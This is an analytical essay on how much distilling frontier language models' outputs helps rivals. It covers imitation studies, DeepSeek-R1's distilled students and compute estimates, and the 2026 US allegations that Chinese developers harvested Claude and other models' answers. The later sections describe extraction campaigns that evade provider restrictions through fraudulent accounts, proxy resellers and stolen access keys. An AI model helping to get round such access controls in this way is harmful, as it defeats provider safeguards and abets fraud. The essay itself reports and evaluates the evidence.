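Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that most distillation is closer to data cleaning than to copying, since a model reads a great deal of text to produce a little good training data. He says many APIs can do this work, although one is usually best. If so, developers denied the newest model could still use others, but these would be less effective. All four uses also move computation onto the provider's chips, which helps a developer that has money but can't buy enough chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed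 more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

### Early copies learned style more than ability

In early 2023 several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies did no better than before the training, and some did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

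In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of a single factual test. Training on these brought the student model close to ChatGPT's score on that test, while training on 100,000 general conversations had not improved the score at all. The team concluded that copying a narrow skill was feasible, but that copying all of ChatGPT's skills would take a far larger and more varied dataset or a better starting model.

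Copiers have since gained more training data and better starting models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, that DeepSeek produced mostly with R1, its own reasoning model. The total, about 4.3 billion tokens, is 29 times the largest amount in the 2023 study. The examples contained the full reasoning, and for reasoning problems DeepSeek kept only correct answers. The models trained on them were recent open-weight models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and were better to begin with than those in the 2023 study. The results still fit the earlier finding about narrow skills, because three-quarters of the examples were mathematics or programming.

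### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek trained the students only on this text, without R1's probabilities or any later reinforcement learning. The table gives their percentage scores on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Billions of weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
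| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning, not distilled | 32 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | not published | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

How much ability a student loses as it shrinks depends on the test. The student with 1.5 billion weights scored 10 points lower than the one with 32 billion on MATH, 28 lower on GPQA and 44 lower on AIME. MATH alone would make the loss look small, but the smallest student's GPQA score isn't far above the 25% that guessing would earn. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so their mathematics scores probably overstate how well the method works.

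Knowledge transferred less well than mathematical reasoning. Even the smallest student beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, on both mathematics tests, but none of the Qwen students matched it on GPQA, a test that requires knowing a lot of science.

The two 32-billion-weight models are the most useful to compare because both started from the same base model. One learned from R1's text and the other by trial and error, over more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 26 points higher on AIME and 7 points higher on GPQA. This is good evidence that a developer with a small model and a strong teacher does better to copy first. It is weaker evidence about developers at the frontier, whose models are much larger. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone hardly helped its models of 7 and 16 billion weights on AIME but worked well on larger ones,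 so the advantage of copying may shrink as the student model gets larger.

### Controlled tests in 2026

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on how far ahead the teacher is and whether its answers include the reasoning. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen student with 7 billion weights was trained on answers from a newer Qwen model with 14 billion. The student was already capable and shared much of its pre-training with the teacher, and its score on MATH problems did not improve (68.4% before, 67.8% after). When the experimenters removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers, training on them lowered the student's score from 68.4% to 31.4%.

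*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found similarly little benefit from a small amount of data. After training on 1,000 answers without reasoning traces, a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 32.6% to 34.0% on the same kind of problem. DeepSeek's student of that size reached 83.9%, but it had 800 times as many examples, complete reasoning and a base model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison can't show which of the three mattered most. Detailed reasoning seems to matter on its own. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, two teachers were about equally accurate, but the one trained to write shorter answers produced weaker students.

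Hiding or summarising the reasoning reduces what a copier learns but doesn't eliminate it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that students trained on commercial models' summaries still gained "nontrivial capability". It also notes that a real copier can pick out the most instructive examples, which a simple experiment doesn't do.

Narrow skills are still the easiest to copy. The cloud company Together AI distilled Lao translation from Kimi K3.1 Pro into Qwen3.8-27B, which had been replying in Thai when asked for Lao. According to Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, Qwen reached 93% of the teacher's score without losing its ability in Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it had a reason to choose an example that worked. Lambert mentions cases in which a particular teacher's text unexpectedly made the student worse.

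### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less. Chinese developers face a roughly tenfold compute disadvantage, so on this estimate distillation narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and each piece of it has a weakness.

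To reach their GPQA scores, the models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than models that learned without a teacher. To reach their MATH scores, they needed at least a hundred times less. The reduction therefore depends on the test, and it is likely to be smaller for a broader range of skills. According to Epoch AI's notes, the distilled models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on text. If DeepSeek's account is right, the results are more relevant to copying through an API, although R1's reasoning was fully visible and that of most American models isn't.

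Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are a third case. Judging by their speed, they may be several times smaller than their teacher models, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI had full access to the teacher models, including their output probabilities. The mini models also do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall. The three cases measure savings in different things: compute, training tokens and model size.

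The estimate covers training but not experiments, and a follower should in theory need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this effect in the accounts that MiniMax and Z.AI published before listing their shares. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final training runs, as the theory predicts, but Z.AI didn't, and Epoch AI considers the result inconclusive.

A saving in compute can be turned into time with some assumptions. Suppose that training compute is the only thing holding the rival back. Each year, the rival's compute grows and better methods reduce the amount that a given ability requires. Let g be these two factors multiplied together, and let s be the saving from distillation. Then:

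**months gained = 12 × log s / log g**

If g is 10, a threefold saving brings the rival to a given ability 5.7 months earlier, and a fivefold saving 8.4 months earlier. If g is 30, the figures are 3.9 and 5.7 months. These rates are illustrative, but the same saving gains less time when the field moves faster. The figures compare distillation with having no teacher at all. A rival that loses access to one model can still learn from others, so withholding that model delays it less.

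### How much text copiers have collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. Anthropic later accused a fourth developer, Alibaba, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. At Lambert's rate, that is about 450 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. The table compares these amounts with known training sets.

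| Text | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Largest ChatGPT set in the 2023 imitation study | 0.15 |
| R1's fine-tuning set, also used for its students | 4.3 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 |
| Claude exchanges alleged in February 2026 | 150–400 |
| All Claude exchanges alleged by October 2026 | 450–1,100 |
| Pre-training text of DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 14,800 |

The February figure is 35 to 93 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens and credits Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's essay gives about 4 billion, which agrees with DeepSeek's table. By either count, the copiers allegedly took enough text to matter for post-training. Lambert says a set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be quite reasonable, and that the alleged amount could "meaningfully improve" a model.

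The same amount is small compared with pre-training. The February figure equals 1 to 3% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, and even the high estimate of the October total is under 8%. Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying all of a model's abilities would require training on a scale much closer to pre-training. The alleged volume is therefore better suited to copying chosen skills, such as programming and using software tools, than to copying everything a model knows.

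Token counts are a rough guide, because Anthropic alleges the number of exchanges and Lambert guesses the number of tokens in each. An exchange may also include long files that the customer sent and Claude didn't write. Quality matters too. DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and discarded the wrong ones, so the 4.3 billion tokens are what remained after filtering. The three developers' alleged shares also differ greatly. DeepSeek's was 150,000 exchanges, or at most 4 billion tokens, which Lambert expects had a negligible effect on its next model.

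### Where reinforcement learning takes over

Even an unlimited supply of copied text would leave a rival with much of the work still to do, because today's best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and each receives a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

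**advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16**

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong answer has one of −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Distilled data is valuable at this point because it gives the student its first successes. If a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. If copied examples raise its success rate to one in 20, 56% of the groups will contain one, and the student will learn from such problems 35 times as often. American developers also use distilled data this way. Thinking Machines, for example, used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning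 its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

After that, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert points out that writing them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A copier therefore still needs chips and has to build the tasks and software in which the model practises. Starting from copied text isn't strictly necessary. DeepSeek trained one large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any example solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

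CNAS replies that a strong model can also grade the student's attempts. How much this helps depends on the task. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a strong grader adds little there. If the problem is new, the teacher's final answer can serve as the answer key, even when the provider hides the reasoning. Judging whether a model has correctly converted a large program into another language is much harder, and CNAS argues that it takes a very capable grader. DeepSeek's experience supports this. Where it had no reliable way to score answers, as in writing, it relied on examples checked by people and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

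Grading every attempt through a foreign API would be awkward. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million attempts, and a rival training at that scale would have to send out each one and wait for a score while its own chips sat idle or did other work. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, but Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that those grades were used in a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

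A rival could instead use the stronger model to train a grader of its own. DeepSeek built one for general helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. Its own earlier model judged each pair four times, making 264,000 judgments, far fewer than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges. But a home-made grader has flaws that the student learns to exploit. In one DeepSeek run, the grader's scores kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell.

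The reply weakens the case that reinforcement learning makes copying unimportant, but mainly for tasks that are hard to check. Those tasks now matter more because the leading models compete on long programming and office projects. For mathematics and other easily checked problems, a rival with enough chips has less need to copy another model's answers once its own model has begun to solve them.

The value of withholding also depends on whether a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Kevin Xu asserts in Interconnected that it never can, although the researchers who built it may go on to do better. Lambert disagrees, citing Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. If Xu is right, withholding new models limits distillation to the level of the last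 public one, whereas if Lambert is right, a rival could start from that model and keep improving.

### Why no one has measured the effect in months

Researchers can't retrain a Chinese developer's model with the distilled data left out, so they look for traces of the data's effect in the finished model, and those traces fit more than one explanation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This could be because science and programming are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for. SCSP likewise warns that benchmark results can't separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, the lag behind American models also reflects smuggled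 chips, purchased training environments and espionage.

CNAS also infers the benefit of copying from the fact that companies do it, arguing that competitive companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they went to such trouble for nothing. This shows that the benefit exceeds the cost, but querying an API costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a company would do it to save a few weeks as readily as to save a year.

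Researchers could still get an estimate from a smaller experiment by training copies of one open-weight base model in different ways, each with the same compute budget, including the cost of the teacher's answers.

| Training given to the same base model | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Own data and reinforcement learning only | The rival's speed without any teacher |
| The same, plus text from the newest public model | The value of distillation as a whole |
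| The same, plus text from a model six months older | What the rival loses when the newest model is withheld |
| The same, plus text and grading from the newest model | The extra value of a strong grader |

The researchers would measure how much compute each version needed to reach the same score on private tests, then convert the difference into months. The comparison between the newest teacher and the older one matters most for policy, because withholding a model usually leaves its predecessors available. If the students of these two teachers needed similar amounts of compute, withholding the newest model would cause little delay, even if distillation itself helped a great deal.

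The base model should date from before the teacher's release, so that it hasn't already absorbed the teacher's answers from the web. DeepSeek took this precaution when it tested reinforcement learning on a Qwen model released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because the results for models trained on R1's answers depended heavily on size. DeepSeek put the chip cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, not counting the base model, which suggests that a university or government laboratory could afford a modest version of the experiment.

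Extending the result to frontier models would be harder. CNAS expects a strong grader to have a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on those that take 10 million, and experiments on small models mostly use shorter problems.

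## Whether Chinese developers copied American models: the record from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Most of what the public knows about Chinese copying of American models comes from the US government and from American companies that say they were copied. Their accusations tend to merge three questions: whether Chinese developers trained on the answers of American models, whether any rule forbade it, and whether it shortened China's lag. Evidence on one question can be nearly useless for answering the others. For example, a company's logs may show who sent it ten million queries, but not how much the answers improved a model trained in Beijing.

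### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a wide scale.

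DeepSeek gave its fullest answer to the copying claim when Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by those models, but said it had not added any on purpose. Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data.

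Two facts support DeepSeek's case on reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, the obvious model to copy, from customers. And R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without example solutions, came close to R1 in competition mathematics. Text from OpenAI's models could still have helped with other skills, such as writing. OpenAI may have better evidence than it has shown, but what it has made public doesn't prove its accusation.

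### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has given far more detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic also said it had identified the companies by comparing network addresses, payment patterns and the technical data attached to each request. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to individual researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

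This is good evidence that people at the three companies sent the requests. The evidence that they trained on the answers is less direct, because Anthropic could not see the training. It inferred the purpose from the requests, which targeted the same narrow skills tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. It is hard to think of a reason other than training for a rival developer to send such requests.

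In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's figures rose again in September, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

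| Developer | Exchanges alleged in September | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic named two more companies without giving counts. It said that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company to collect such records itself.

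SCSP's October total of 44.8 million exchanges is far too low because it covers only the February and June accusations. Adding February's 16 million to the September figures gives about 206 million, leaving out the June letter because its period overlaps. At Nathan Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that is 2.1 to 5.2 trillion tokens, or 14 to 35% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, up from less than 8% for SCSP's total. The alleged collection is therefore no longer small compared with pre-training, although almost three-quarters of it is attributed to Alibaba.

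Not all of this was useful training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. Customers' questions are less systematic training data than questions a developer has chosen for that purpose. Most of Z.AI's requests were for cleaning up text it had already collected.

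The dates also raise a problem with Anthropic's charge that Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, had tested a Qwen 3.5 model and Qwen 3.6 Plus by 24 April, so answers Alibaba collected between May and July cannot have trained them. Those answers could have trained Qwen 3.7 or later versions of the older models. If Claude did help with the earlier releases, Alibaba must have been collecting answers before the period Anthropic counted.

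SCSP treats all these numbers as allegations by the provider, since nobody outside Anthropic has verified them. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, which gives it a reason to stress the threat. But it is also about to sell shares, which gives it a reason to play the threat down. The title *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) suggests that the company would not gain by telling investors that rivals can copy its product.

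### The government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum on what the White House calls adversarial distillation. Citing government information, he wrote that foreign groups were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He told agencies and companies to share what they knew and look for ways to hold the copiers to account, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique of the US crackdown.

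The memorandum adds little to the evidence. Its figure of "tens of thousands" of accounts resembles the one Anthropic published two months earlier. A State Department cable from the same period named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies as Anthropic's February report. The government may have had its own sources, but its first accusations could equally have repeated the companies' findings.

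Fedasiuk reports that in July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark in this sense is a hidden pattern in a model's output that another model trained on that output can pick up. Finding one in a Chinese model would be better evidence that it was trained on American output than any log of requests, because the pattern would be in the model itself. But it would not show how the developer got that output, which could have come from the web or through another Chinese model that had learned from it.

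The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made the most detailed government accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through cloud providers, through services that pass requests on to several developers, and through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get round geographic restrictions.

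Five of the six companies in the advisory, all but StepFun, also appear in Anthropic's September report, which adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap lends the claims some support, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The advisory also lists OpenAI, Google and xAI models that the companies allegedly copied, which Anthropic's evidence does not cover.

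The agencies also argue that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it, but their figures don't establish this. They cite billions of tokens across all six companies since late 2024, when R1's fine-tuning set alone held billions. Anthropic's much larger counts would be better evidence.

### Which DeepSeek models could the listed teachers have trained?

The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

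| Listed model | Public release | DeepSeek versions it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1, and everything later |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025, R1 update of May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
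| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.2, in trial form from September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Final V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product name. The nearest nano model, GPT-4.1 nano, dates from April 2025.

The list makes sense only if "R1 and V3" means the whole family of models that DeepSeek built on them. Even then, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, which conflicts with the period the agencies give. The agencies may have combined evidence from different dates under one heading. Claude Sonnet 4 also came out only six days before R1's May update, which is enough time to collect answers but hardly enough to train on them and test the result.

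Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a small version of one of them could have contributed to the original R1. None of these was a reasoning model, and o1 is not on the list. The advisory therefore doesn't identify a source for the reasoning ability that made R1 famous. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the value of copied data. But that figure was for the December 2024 version of V3, and most of the listed models were too late to influence it.

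China's lag behind the American frontier on the Epoch index was smallest when DeepSeek released R1. The advisory gives reasons to think that DeepSeek used answers from American models to keep its own models up to date during 2025, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek got so close in the first place.

The MiniMax entry has a similar fault. The agencies say that MiniMax improved its M2 model with answers from Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Only a later version of M2 could have used Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The dates are consistent with the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o, which was over a year old when K2 appeared in July 2025.

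### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

Six days after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory also alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

Moonshot had little time to copy Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals (IBTimes UK, *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). Anthropic responded by switching the model off for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), so the resellers lost it too. It was back by 1 July (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government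 standoff*). Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, as the research firm SemiAnalysis confirms.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 3 |
| 12 June to 1 July | Switched off for everyone | 19 |
| 1 to 16 July | Available | 15 |

Fable 5 was therefore available for about 18 of the 37 days before K3 appeared. Three days would have been enough to collect a useful amount of text. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July average 250,000 a day. If it had sent all of them to Fable 5 for three days, it would have had 750,000 answers, or roughly 7.5 to 19 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. That is more than R1's whole fine-tuning set. A copier can switch to a new model within a day, as MiniMax did in February. Moonshot could also have kept using the stored answers while Fable 5 was unavailable.

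K3's training schedule is the harder constraint. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on a site for sharing AI models, outlines the stages. Moonshot first pre-trained the model, gradually lengthening the texts it could handle from 8,000 tokens to a million. It then fine-tuned the model on worked examples. Next, it used reinforcement learning to produce nine expert versions for different kinds of task and levels of effort. Finally, it trained a single model to match the experts.

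Moonshot is very unlikely to have used Fable 5's answers in K3's pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes about three months, and K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, so Moonshot must have started long before June. Fable 5 could not have been a teacher in the last stage either, because the student learned from Moonshot's own experts in that stage.

Answers from 9 to 12 June could have gone into the fine-tuning examples if Moonshot had not yet finished that stage. That would have left under five weeks for reinforcement learning, merging the experts, testing and launch, which is tight but possible. Answers from July came too late for that order of work, unless Moonshot repeated some fine-tuning or used Fable 5 to grade attempts in the last rounds of reinforcement learning.

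Artificial Analysis had scored K3 by 17 July, so training after that date can't explain the result. In theory Moonshot could also have continued training after the launch, since it promised the full weights only by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

Older Claude models are much more likely sources for K3 than Fable is. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day sample went to Opus. Opus 4.8 had been on sale for seven weeks when K3 appeared. Anthropic also says that one distillation case involved Fable, but it doesn't name the company, and it describes attempts to copy Fable only in its account of Z.AI. Moonshot may be the unnamed company, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't confirm the government's charge.

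*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected at the time that nobody had produced evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Evidence in Anthropic's later report partly answers that objection, since it makes it very likely that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers while developing K3. It remains unproven that these included enough of Fable 5's answers to matter.

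The difference matters to anyone considering withholding a model. If K3 learned mainly from Opus, keeping Fable 5 private for another six months would have done little to slow it. The 19-day withdrawal can't settle the question, because nobody outside Moonshot knows when the company originally planned to launch K3.

### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February charges when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. DeepSeek's remarks to Nature's reviewers come closest to a detailed defence, but they cover only R1.

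The Chinese government has rejected the accusations more directly. Its embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. On 9 September, the day after the American advisory, the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

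Much of this reply defends distillation as a normal practice, which the accusers already accept. Kratsios called legitimate distillation an essential part of the industry, and Anthropic described it as widely used. Their complaint is about false accounts and hidden identities, which that defense doesn't address.

Fudan University gives specific examples to support the charge of double standards. The first are Alpaca and Vicuna, early models that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained on the output of OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere. Anysphere did not mention at launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but developers found a label in the output that revealed this. Composer 2 is a weak comparison because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to download. Anysphere failed to give credit, but it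 did not need false accounts to get the model. Alpaca and Vicuna are better parallels, although they were small research projects and not commercial rivals to GPT.

### Which rules the copying broke

The clearest breach is contractual. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says the February campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Opening accounts under false names to get around those restrictions would break the terms even if the user never trained a model on Claude's answers.

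Some of the alleged conduct would also be criminal in most countries. Anthropic says that the proxy services create accounts with stolen card details and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. It is less clear how much of this the Chinese developers knew about or ordered, since they could have just bought access from these services. A company that bought records of conversations from a third party, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

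Fudan University noted in May that courts had still set no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's output infringes its intellectual property rights. It would be awkward for American developers to claim copyright in their models' answers, because they have faced lawsuits over the material they train on. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

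Some of the conduct the accusers list was probably not forbidden. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and run without an account. DeepSeek could also have picked up GPT answers from public web pages without breaking OpenAI's terms.

American officials disagree more about the remedy than about the conduct. On 22 April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with other export control bills. Fedasiuk thinks that Washington already has the legal powers to punish the fraud, and that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn saved answers into training data. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over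 distillation.

Legal rules slow a rival mainly when enforcement makes a model's answers harder or more expensive to obtain. Chinese developers were already breaking Anthropic's rules when they allegedly collected 206 million exchanges, so the rules alone did not stop them.

### Did the copying shorten the lag?

NSA, CISA and FBI say companies that distil on an industrial scale have "significantly shorter AI development timelines". The model names and target skills in their advisory are evidence that copying took place, but not of how much time it saved. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it does not express those gains in months.

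From May to July, Alibaba allegedly collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot. Yet Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Moonshot's K3 scored within a point of each other on the Epoch index, too close to separate. If a shortage of copied answers were the main thing holding Chinese developers back, Alibaba should have been ahead. The comparison is crude, because the companies differ in chips and staff, and the benefit of copied text doesn't grow in proportion to its amount. Alibaba may also have used much of its collection in later models.

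The timing fits copying better for DeepSeek. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 80 times the DeepSeek total in its February report. On 13 August a new version of V4 Pro scored six points higher on the index than the April version. American developers would take about five months to gain six points at their recent rate, and DeepSeek took under four. Claude's answers could have contributed to this, but so could another round of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's own tasks, and the scores can't separate the two.

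Sceptics point to progress that copying can't explain. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating AI agents as home-grown. Fudan University argues that a model trained on another model's answers cannot learn that model's internal design from them, and credits DeepSeek with its own methods for handling long texts cheaply. This argument is sound on the cost of running models but weaker on their ability, since a developer can train a model of its own efficient design on answers from another developer's model.

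The Fudan analysis also implicitly concedes that copying matters to Chinese developers. It predicts that American measures against distillation will first cause a sudden rise in costs late in training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, then push Chinese developers to innovate faster.

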